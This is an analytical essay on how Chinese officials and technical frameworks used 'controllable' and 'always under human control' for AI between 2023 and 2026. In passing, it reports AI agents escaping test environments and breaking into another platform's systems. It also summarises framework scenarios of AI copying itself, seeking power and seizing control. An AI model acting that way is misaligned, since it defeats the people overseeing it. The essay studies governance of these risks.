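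"Controllable" again appears twice. The Chinese opening refers to ensuring 其发展的安全性、可靠性、可控性和公平性, the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness "of its development". The official English omits "development" and has "ensuring its safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness", so an English reader could easily take the sentence to be about how AI systems behave. The Chinese is closer to the 2017 plan. The phrase 安全可控 also appears in a list of six principles, after respect for sovereignty and development and before fairness.

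The tenth point, on AI safety, covers much the same ground as the Initiative's fifth proposal.

| Element | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assessment of risk | Yes | Yes |
| Management by category and tier | Yes | Yes |
| Explainable AI | Yes | Yes |
| Predictable AI | Yes | No; transparency and safety instead |
| Traceability | Yes, with no purpose given | Yes, to prevent misuse and abuse |
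| Emergency response | "Rapid and effective response" only | Yes, with sharing of information on threats |
| AI always under human control | Yes | No |

As the row on traceability shows, the 2025 drafters included traceability to stop people from misusing AI services. This does not prove what the earlier drafters meant, but it supports the view that they wrote the Initiative's list of technical features at least partly with ordinary regulation in mind.

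The written plan omitted human control, but Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, spoke of it the same day to more than a thousand officials and business representatives. Opening the conference that published the plan, he said that however technology changes, it "must remain a tool to be harnessed and controlled by humans", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025).

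Li's sentence is about technology in general and does not follow the Initiative's wording. Its most informative word is "tool", which suggests control of use, because people normally control a tool by deciding what to do with it. But the word "remain" makes sense only if AI might become something other than a tool, so the sentence comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the Action Plan.

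The risks that Li named do not support this. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) lists them as machine hallucinations, deep fakes and AI proliferation. Hallucinations are false statements that a model produces, and deep fakes are images, sound or video forged with AI. "Proliferation" is vaguer and may mean only that AI is spreading fast. A model that invents a court case is unreliable, but its users can still turn it off. Li also worried that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and Sobhan's report for Deutsche Welle, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025), led with that worry.

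Each of the two Chinese reports also omits something the other includes. Xinhua leaves out the list of risks, and China Daily leaves out the sentence on human control, so anyone who read only China Daily would wrongly conclude that Li had not said it.

### Two speeches on consecutive days, September 2025

At another Security Council debate on AI, on 24 September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, called on states to uphold "peaceful use, safety and controllability". In his next sentence, he said it is essential to ensure that AI "remains under human control" and to prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). The wording comes from an automatic transcript, not an official record, so no conclusion should be drawn from the absence of "always".

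Both phrases therefore appear side by side in a statement to other governments, but in a passage about war. Ma then asked major countries to be prudent with military AI, warned that arms races, malicious use and misuse might lead to disasters, and ended with terrorists and criminal networks. The sentence can be read as two demands, one about all AI and one about weapons, or as a single demand for human control because of the weapons. Ma was most likely stating the general rule and then naming the case that mattered most to the Security Council. The first half of the sentence refers to AI without qualification, and the Initiative, which he had cited at the start, applies human control to AI in general.

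Ma did not repeat Zhang Jun's 2023 calls for a way to stop AI or for restraint from technology companies. Ma attributed disasters to how states and criminals use AI.

The debate gave Ma an obvious chance to say more. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had briefed the Council on three risks: concentrated power, malicious use, and AI whose behaviour departs from what people intend. He warned that, at the extreme, AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". The American representative, Michael Kratsios, dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. Ma sided with neither. His silence shows that the drafters in Beijing had not made this danger part of their case for human control, though it was hardly a reply to Bengio, since delegates usually read out prepared texts.

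The summaries leave out even some of what Ma did say. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) keeps "security and controllability" as a bottom line but mentions neither human control nor autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a press summary of the whole debate, mentions China only as a supporter of consensus and inclusiveness.

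The next day Ma spoke again in New York, at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025) sets out five principles: sovereign equality, international law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical action. Ma warned that AI could become an instrument of hegemony and promoted China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. He used neither "controllable" nor "human control".

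### What the omissions can prove

The table gives the results in order. The Politburo report is included for comparison, although it addressed a domestic audience.

| Text | "Controllable" | "Under human control" |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Twice: the process of development; AI technologies, beside testing and regulation | No; human supervision only of AI used against AI risks |
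| Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024 | Once, as a heading above fairness and shared risk assessment | No |
| Politburo report, April 2025 | Twice: chips and software; AI, beside monitoring and emergency response | No |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Twice: the development of AI; a list of principles | No |
| Li Qiang's speech, July 2025 | Not in the press reports | Yes, in other words, of technology as a tool |
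| Ma Zhaoxu in the Security Council, 24 September 2025 | Yes, beside peaceful use | Yes, beside autonomous weapons |
| Ma Zhaoxu at the Global Dialogue, 25 September 2025 | No | No |

Ma's two speeches show that leaving out a phrase does not necessarily mean a change in policy. He called for human control on a Wednesday and did not mention it on the Thursday, though he was representing the same government in the same city and its policy had not changed overnight. The first meeting was about peace and security and the second was about who takes part in governing AI, and Ma chose his words to suit each.

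The capacity-building plan's omission of human control tells us very little, because a programme of workshops and laboratories would not be expected to include a rule about it. The plan's use of "controllable" is more surprising. The omission is better evidence in the other two documents, which both cover safety at some length and follow the Initiative closely. Each leaves out the clause on human control but keeps the clauses around it, which is unlikely to have happened twice by chance.

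China had almost certainly not dropped the idea, because it submitted the 2023 Initiative to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development for a panel in Geneva on 17 November 2025, with "always remains under human control" unchanged. The Initiative came first in the submission, which also included the Shanghai Declaration and the two action plans, all in full and in both languages. A government that had abandoned the phrase would not have offered it to a UN body as its contribution on AI. The submission is a set of existing texts without commentary, so it does not freshly endorse that clause in particular. But it shows that the Initiative was still China's stated position and that the later texts had been added to it without replacing it.

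Other explanations are harder to tell apart. The drafters may have thought that "controllable" already implied human control. They may have thought that a duty on developers did not belong in texts asking governments to cooperate. Or they may have been following a wider shift in priorities. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), a Fudan University report, describes a general turn after early 2025 from safety towards development and investment, and mentions the AI summits in Paris and India and the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes. On that account, Chinese diplomats were writing for audiences that had become less interested in safety. That shift cannot explain the Shanghai Declaration, which came out earlier, in mid-2024.

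The omissions show that officials treated "controllable" as close to compulsory in a formal document on AI, whatever its subject, but still treated human control as optional. The Initiative had applied the phrase about human control to every developer of AI, but it was becoming associated with weapons and was used mainly in arms diplomacy. Apart from Li's sentence about tools, its clearest uses in these two years concerned nuclear decisions, weapon systems and the use of force.

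Chinese institutions were using the word 失控 (loss of control) at the time, so the diplomats' silence about it cannot mean that the subject was unknown or forbidden in China. Liu and Xu (2025), two scholars of Marxism at a university in Chengdu, surveyed China's approach to global AI safety in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*. For concern about loss of control, they cite version 2.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, published in the same month as Ma's speeches, and a statement by scientists on the risk of losing control of AI that surpasses human intelligence, agreed in Shanghai around the time of Li's speech. They praise the Action Plan for its coverage of risk prevention, data management and international cooperation. Although they are sympathetic to China's approach and were looking for evidence that the country took the danger seriously, they do not cite the diplomatic texts for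 concern about loss of control.

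## 2026: Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech and the statements that followed

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time and offered other governments four points of advice. The one on risk is headed 强化风险意识,确保安全可控, "strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable".

Xi said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that countries should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He asked them to set up laws and systems for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in order to strengthen security, stop "abuses and malicious use" and keep AI "always under human control". He then objected to governments that overstretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others.

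The Chinese for "always under human control" is the formula from the 2023 Initiative, unchanged. The sentences around it are different.

### "A trusted tool"

The official English translation reads "should be a trusted tool", but the Chinese verb is 成为, "to become", so Xi was describing a condition that AI has yet to reach. The 2021 code of ethics had used the word for "trusted", 可信, alongside "controllable", and explained the pair as people's power to refuse, leave or stop an AI service.

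The word "tool" suggests control over how AI is used, because a tool has no aims of its own. Yet earlier in the speech Xi had asked how humans should get along with machines once the machines begin to think, which is an odd question to ask about a tool. He didn't answer it directly. The two remarks together suggest that Xi thought people have to make sure AI remains a tool. They don't show that he was thinking of machines resisting control, because people also can't trust a product that is merely unreliable.

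"Inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) is a more technical expression. China's cybersecurity standards committee already used both terms in its Safety Frameworks, where inherent risks come from the technology itself and risks from the way people apply AI form a separate class. Xi did not name that class, but he mentioned misuse later in the same sentence, so he covered dangers from both the technology and its users.

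### Misuse and human control in one sentence

In Chinese, the sentence ends with three short phrases, each with a verb and an object, separated only by commas: 筑牢安全底线,防范滥用恶用,确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下. The official English adds "and" before the phrase on human control, which makes it look like the last item in a list of separate aims.

The Chinese can also be read to mean that AI stays under human control because governments have drawn a firm line and stopped people from misusing it. Drafters often end such a string with 确保, "ensure", to state the result of everything before it. Xi's proposed measures fit this reading well. Laws, warnings and emergency services affect companies and criminals at least as directly as they affect a model's behaviour, and Xi proposed the same set of measures for preventing misuse and for keeping AI under human control.

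Other parts of the speech support the reading that Xi meant two separate dangers, misuse and loss of control. Near the end, he said that the faster AI technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve 防范失控的措施, "measures to forestall loss of control". He had used the same verb, 防范, for misuse. The official translators wrote "prevent" for misuse and "forestall" for loss of control, so an English reader cannot see that Xi spoke of guarding against both in the same way. He also listed these measures separately from precise "oversight and governance", which makes it harder to read 失控 ("loss of control") as another word for weak regulation.

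The 2023 Initiative, too, dealt with misuse and human control in different sentences and assigned them to different people. The 2026 sentence is therefore better read as describing two overlapping dangers, though the grammar alone is not conclusive. Xi gave no example of AI out of control.

Between these passages Xi turned to China's own policy and compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day. He said better laws, policies, application norms and ethical principles would keep it "safe, secure and controllable" and let it run fast and steadily. In 2023 China's ambassador had warned the Security Council about a wild horse that slips its reins, whereas Xi's horse is valuable and has a competent rider, evidently the state.

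Xi said that humanity's common values must "shape the values of AI". He was probably talking about culture rather than alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, although alignment researchers could say the same thing. He made the remark while discussing respect for different civilisations, and his worry in that passage was that AI might wear away the world's cultural diversity. "Humanity's common values" (全人类共同价值) is also a slogan of his diplomacy.

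### What had changed since 2023

In 2023 the phrase about human control appeared in the fifth of eleven proposals, and the foreign ministry's spokesperson left it out of the summary. In 2026 Xi himself said it, in one of his four main points. For officials who take their language from the leader, Xi's use of the phrase carries more weight than its appearance in an annex to a UN letter.

Xi also placed the duty on states rather than developers. He addressed "all countries" (各国) and left out the Initiative's requirements that AI be explainable and predictable. A government cannot redesign a model, but it can license, inspect and punish the company that makes it. The strongest reason for reading the 2023 clause as a statement about how systems behave was that it placed the duty only on developers, which the speech does not do. Monitoring and early warning could still cover a model's behaviour,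 since Xi called for "technological" monitoring (技术监测), but he did not specify what officials should watch for.

The objection to overstretching national security had not appeared beside the formula before, although the Initiative had opposed technological monopolies and coercive measures in another proposal. Xi introduced it with 同时, "at the same time", directly after the sentence on human control. He was asking other governments to keep AI under control without using security as a reason to shut out another country's technology. American restrictions on chips are the obvious target. Foreign companies had made much the same complaint a decade earlier about China's own "secure and controllable" rules for banks.

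### How specialists read the speech

In a DigiChina forum on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, wrote that "controllability" had long been a theme of Chinese policy and could refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The speech's explicit reference to 失控 (loss of control), however, was new. Xi had warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January 2026, but this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, and he made it in public.

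Arcesati read the term "inherent" as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the design of models and about unpredictable behaviour, but she did not conclude that Chinese leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community. An essay published in the party's top theory journal the day before the speech suggested to her that the party was leaning towards a broader idea of human control, one that includes preserving human judgement, subjectivity and power.

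On this broader idea, people could lose control of AI by letting it think and decide for them, even if no machine disobeyed them. The idea resembles the human alienation that Chinese philosophers have discussed, and it may be related to the puzzling "robot alienation" of the 2017 plan. It also fits Xi's question about how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. But an essay in a party journal is not the drafters' own explanation of the speech, and Arcesati wrote only that the party "would seem" to be leaning this way.

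Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was struck by where the phrase "inherent and secondary" risks appeared, because leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks, often only briefly. Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift and attributed it to China's progress in AI. When Chinese models lagged, decision-makers thought that regulating applications was enough and that the safety of foundation models (large general-purpose systems on which companies build products) was a distant problem. Now that the models were close to the frontier, in Lu's view, Beijing needed to engage with concerns other countries shared if it wanted to lead. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposed only modest requirements on foundation models.

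If Lu is right about the motive, the foreign audience may explain much of the wording, but it cannot explain all of it, because Xi had also raised the subject with Chinese officials and scientists. He had used the language of lost control when he addressed the Politburo six months earlier, and Lu herself mentions that he spoke at length about AI safety at a national science conference a few days before the speech.

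Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China took the passage to mean that regulation was coming. She expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, although Xi had also reaffirmed his support for open-source AI. Her reading best fits the means listed in the speech, because all of them are actions a state takes.

The discussions at the conference were more concrete. Samm Sacks, who attended some of the smaller sessions, reported that they dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. One question was whether humanoid robots should have identity numbers, as citizens do, so that someone could monitor and assess them in real time. The numbers would help officials trace misused robots and help engineers recall faulty ones.

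### "Fear-mongering" and "getting out of control"

Two months later, statements by the heads of leading American AI companies gave the Chinese foreign ministry an occasion to explain its position. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed.

On the Monday, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. He added that AI affected the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development, but he did not mention control.

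Xinhua, the state news agency, published two English accounts of this answer. The afternoon version, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), attributes Amodei's appeal to growing fears of misuse. The late-evening version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), drops misuse and instead reports that Amodei thought a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. That detail helps explain why Guo spoke of confrontation, since the appeal for restraint he was answering also cast China as a threat. Neither version mentions the danger of models escaping human control, which Anthropic's researchers had also warned about.

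On the Tuesday a journalist asked Guo about the same appeals and also how China assessed the risks of AI. This time he answered at length. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that AI's "incredible speed" made it all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". The sentence closely follows the end of Xi's July speech, with its parts in the same order. In the English, "it" refers to AI, whereas Xi's Chinese did not specify what might get out of control.

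Guo then said that China gives equal emphasis to development and security, takes inherent and secondary risks seriously, and is improving its laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules to prevent abuse and misuse and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He pointed to version 3.0 of the Safety Framework, released the day before. Xinhua's English text includes both the equal emphasis and the word "reliable", unlike the official English text of Xi's speech.

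Guo's two answers are consistent if he was objecting on Monday to the remedy and the tone. On Tuesday he said that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone and that the UN should be the main channel. A slowdown agreed among American executives, one of whom wanted to keep China behind, would not meet that standard even if the danger were real. Guo endorsed safeguards on moral and practical grounds but never endorsed a slower pace.

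Guo's two answers still conflict somewhat. On Monday he dismissed a warning as fear-mongering without separating the claim that AI is dangerous from the claim that China is. The next day he accepted a version of the first claim himself. A government that wants measures against AI "getting out of control" has some reason to welcome others' warnings that it might. The ministry probably answers hostile remarks about China in a different tone from questions about risk, and the journalist's second question was about risk.

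The Tuesday answer is also useful for comparing the two official phrases. The table sets it beside Xi's statements.

| Statement | Means | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Laws, policies, application rules and ethics; monitoring, warning and emergency response | AI that is safe, reliable and controllable |
| Xi to all countries, July 2026 | Laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response | No misuse; AI always under human control |
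| Xi on China's own policy, July 2026 | Laws, policies, application norms and ethics | AI that is safe, reliable and controllable |
| Guo on China's own policy, September 2026 | Laws, policies, application norms and ethics | No misuse; AI that is safe, reliable and controllable |

In April 2025, the stated aim of the measures was "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. In July 2026, Xi split the measures into two lists. The list for other countries ends with human control, while the one for China keeps the three-part phrase. Guo then used the three-part phrase where Xi had put human control, after the prevention of misuse. Officials seem to treat the two phrases as nearly equivalent and to choose between them according to audience.

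This makes clear that humans are the ones who must be able to control AI, which the word "controllable" doesn't specify. But it also suggests that "always under human control" may require no more than Chinese officials already mean by "controllable", and the methods they list for achieving that are mostly regulation.

### What Reuters reported

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times on the day of Guo's first answer, concluded that the authorities consider the risk of advanced AI escaping effective human oversight serious enough to plan for. Its best evidence comes from domestic documents. The Safety Frameworks have described a loss-of-control scenario since 2024, and guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026 by the internet regulator and other bodies name "operational loss of control" as a security risk.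 Under these guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

The evidence from leaders and diplomats is thinner. Reuters cites Xi's remarks on intrinsic and derivative risks and on human control but omits the clause on misuse between them. This makes the technology's own dangers and human control look more closely linked than they are in the speech. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged caution with military AI, but the aim was to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

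Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and the most senior official quoted on AI risk that week, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. His concern about what a capable foreign model might do to Chinese networks is much closer to the security disputes of the 2010s than to the fear of an AI that no one can control.

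By then there had been real cases of AI escaping control. Reuters mentions that OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August. Guo did not refer to either case in the answers Xinhua reported, so it is unclear whether the ministry meant its phrase about AI "getting out of control" to cover them.

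### Three wordings for human control

During his state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xi spoke of human control twice on 24 September, at the welcoming ceremony and in his talks with President Donald Trump. His wording in Chinese differed between the two occasions, and he did not use the formula on either. The Chinese texts are the full version of his remarks at the ceremony and Xinhua's report of the talks.

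| Occasion | Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 17 July | 人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | AI is at all times under humankind's control | "AI is always under human control" |
| White House ceremony, 24 September | 人工智能发展始终受控于人 | AI's development is at all times subject to people's control | "the development of AI is always under human control" |
| Talks with Trump, 24 September | 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控 | Maintain humankind's management and control of AI technology | "AI must be kept under human control" |

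In Chinese, what must stay under control changes from AI to its development and then to the technology. The 2017 plan also required the development of AI to stay controllable. An English reader would miss the change and think that Xi had repeated himself. *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the translation of the ceremony remarks, even uses the standard English of the formula.

管控, the word from the talks, is the administrative term that the 2017 plan used for a regulator's "control capabilities". Xi also used it at the ceremony, when he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to 管控好 AI, which the translators rendered as "manage". The last version in the table is the foreign ministry's English for the talks, which Stan quotes in *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) makes the two governments responsible: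 "the two sides should maintain human control over AI technologies".

Readers can make too much of these differences. At the ceremony Xi paired 受控于人, "subject to people's control", with 造福于民, "of benefit to the people", and the drafters may have chosen the words for their matching rhythm. The report of the talks is a summary by journalists, so it may not give his exact words. Still, Xi reworded "always under human control" twice within ten weeks of his most prominent use of it, so the phrase is not as fixed as "safe, reliable and controllable".

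The report of the talks also bears on the pairing in the July speech. Xi first proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and together prevent the misuse of AI. He then spoke, in a separate sentence, of human control, a people-centred approach and AI that serves human progress. Here preventing misuse is a task for the two governments and human control is a general principle, which supports treating them as separate subjects. But human control also sounds less like a defence against a particular danger than it did in Shanghai.

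Publicly, however, Trump posted hours before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Nothing in the Chinese report supports his claim about China. Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology.

### The China–US dialogue on AI

The dialogue that Xi wanted to continue had begun as part of trade talks. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Guo announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes him on promoting AI's development and improving its governance, with no mention of control. Fudan University, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. China's commerce ministry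 said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Both governments announced a more permanent arrangement at the end of Xi's visit. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue".

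In the White House text, "superintelligence" is Trump's new name for AI of every sort. Researchers use the word more narrowly, for AI that far surpasses people, the kind most often discussed in connection with loss of control. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the State Council kept "AI". China had not agreed to a dialogue about superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

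Neither announcement uses either of China's phrases about control or defines an "incident". A hospital system failure, a cyberattack by criminals and an agent that escapes its test environment could all qualify. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina gave one reason for such a channel: one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. In that case the loss of control would be real, but the greatest danger would come from the human response to it. She also recommended a dialogue on terminology, and the two names used for the present dialogue suggest that this is needed.

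On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether a bilateral channel meant China had moved towards the American approach. He replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that talks with Washington were an important way to advance AI for good. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) does not quote him on human control.

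### October to early December

The statements that followed were mostly about rivalry. On 4 November another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, rejected a British assessment that China was highly likely to frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. According to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), she said that AI's cybersecurity risks are a common challenge and need new international rules under the UN, and that Britain's conduct would damage its credibility in cooperation on AI safety. A week later Bessent said that the United States and China had launched their AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). There is no known Chinese account of what the two sides discussed.

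On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. No Chinese reply was known by 5 December. Beijing could accept Burnham's statement without changing its position, since Xi had said almost the same thing in July. Burnham also gave a reason that Xi had not: AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

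## How the technical safety frameworks explain control

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the foreign ministry's spokesman cited in September 2026, is a long technical catalogue of AI risks and what developers, companies and users should do about them. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published three versions, in September 2024, 2025 and 2026. All three describe AI escaping human control, a danger that the 2023 Initiative does not name.

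TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) also states in its first paragraph that its purpose is to implement the Initiative. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of version 3.0, gives the same purpose for versions 1.0 and 2.0. A reader might therefore take the frameworks as the missing explanation of "always under human control".

### A regulator's guidance

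The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that also published the Initiative in 2023, has guided the project. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre jointly released version 2.0. That version's acknowledgements include leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, 新华网 lists the regulator's data and technology centre among the drafters. Neither account mentions the foreign ministry.

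None of the three versions is law. The official announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document" of the committee. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, a report for a state newspaper, credits it to the Chinese government as a whole, which makes it sound more authoritative than a technical document. According to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng told state television that version 3.0 is not compulsory but gives regulators a standard to measure companies against.

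Guidance of this sort can quickly turn into formal standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect, according to Sheehan and Singer.

### Version 1.0: one risk among 26

Version 1.0 sorts 26 risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and include opaque algorithms, biased data and faulty components. Application risks come from how people use it and include false information, cyberattacks, crime and discrimination. The last of the 26, listed among the ethical risks, is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". Such an AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans".

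No Chinese diplomatic text had been so explicit about AI in general. But TC260 did little with the idea. None of the four principles in Version 1.0 mentions loss of control. A table at the end matches each risk with technical countermeasures, but it lists only one for uncontrollable AI, emergency controls on systems in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Such controls could help a power company shut down a faulty program but would do little about an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere. The English text also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, for financial or transport systems that fail after improper use or an outside attack.

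Elsewhere in version 1.0, "human control" appears in the advice to users in key sectors. TC260 asks them to supervise what AI does, ensure it remains "subject to human control" and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. It also asks them to audit their systems for "safety, reliability, and controllability". The Initiative had asked developers to keep AI under human control, but the developer guidelines in version 1.0 do not cover this. They cover testing, alignment and the ability to return to an earlier version of a product.

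Less than a year after the Initiative, the committee carrying it out used both of China's phrases about control to describe what a ministry or hospital should do with AI it has adopted. It did not connect either phrase with an AI that seizes control. It also replaced "controllable" with "transparent" in the Initiative's list of desirable qualities, asking for AI that is "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent".

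### Version 2.0: a new principle

The principle of "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) first appeared in version 2.0, on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) cites Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the new version a "major leap" and said the core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The internet regulator published his commentary on its website.

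According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, Version 2.0 also has a third class of risk, called "derivative" or "secondary", for AI's wider effects on society and the environment. Jiang places the warning about AI seizing control in this class. The framework now says that sudden leaps in intelligence "cannot be excluded" and might lead AI to compete with humanity for control.

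This version's measures fit the danger better. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, according to Sheehan and Singer. For extreme situations, the framework recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control", similar to the stop button China's ambassador requested at the Security Council in 2023.

In a commentary, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the new principle was meant to keep AI's evolution "safe, reliable and controllable", guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival, and keep AI firmly under human control. He thus linked both official phrases to the most severe form of loss of control. Sheehan and Singer consider such commentaries a useful but imperfect guide to how officials will apply the framework.

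Most of version 2.0 concerns other risks. It covers nearly thirty, including falling demand for labour, the electricity and water that data centres use, and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. Another is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is a risk of misuse, in which people lose control of dangerous knowledge when AI gives it to terrorists, and the AI may be doing exactly what its user asks.

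Sheehan and Singer expected political content to remain the regulators' main concern, as it had been in China's binding AI rules. They also suggested that the party fears AI escaping human control partly because the party would lose control too. If so, concern about losing control of AI is hard to separate in practice from concern about political control.

### Version 3.0: Xi's words under a heading on loss of control

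TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, eight weeks after Xi's Shanghai speech. Its preface uses the heading of his point on risk, 强化风险意识、确保安全可控 ("strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable"), as a guiding principle. It also promises answers to AI's four "questions of the era", apparently the ones Xi asked in Shanghai. Unlike version 1.0, it does not mention the Initiative.

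The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". It says AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can predict and control.

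The Chinese text is firmer than some English accounts. Thorbecke (2026), in the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, summarises it as saying that AI "may show" such a trend, but the Chinese verb phrase, 已显现出, means "has already shown". The text leaves open whether people will lose control as a result.

This passage raises the possibility that the speed and direction of AI's evolution might exceed human control. The 2017 plan similarly called for AI's development to stay controllable, but the passage gives a new reason that people could lose control, which is that AI might improve itself. The word for control is 掌控, "to have in hand", which China's ambassador used in 2023 when he spoke of risks beyond human control.

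Principle 1.5 keeps the heading on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. In the first of its two sentences, TC260 calls for stronger prevention of prominent risks such as 智能体行为失控, "loss of control over the behaviour of agents", and for international consensus on governance and trustworthy use of AI worldwide. TC260 specifies what might get out of control, which Xi did not do when he mentioned 失控 ("loss of control") in July.

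The second sentence closely follows Xi's. It lists the same means: laws, technological monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. It then repeats the three phrases that ended Xi's sentence, on firming up the safety bottom line, preventing misuse and malicious use, and keeping AI always under human control.

The committee therefore put a sentence that could refer to several dangers under a heading that includes "preventing loss of control". This is the strongest official support for reading "always under human control" as a safeguard against AI that acts beyond human direction. The support is incomplete because the same sentence also includes an instruction to prevent misuse. In the heading, 失控 ("loss of control") may be broad enough to include people misusing AI. More likely, misuse belongs to the heading's other half, "trustworthy application", and human control belongs to "preventing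 loss of control", since each half would then match a phrase in the sentence. The drafters did not spell this out.

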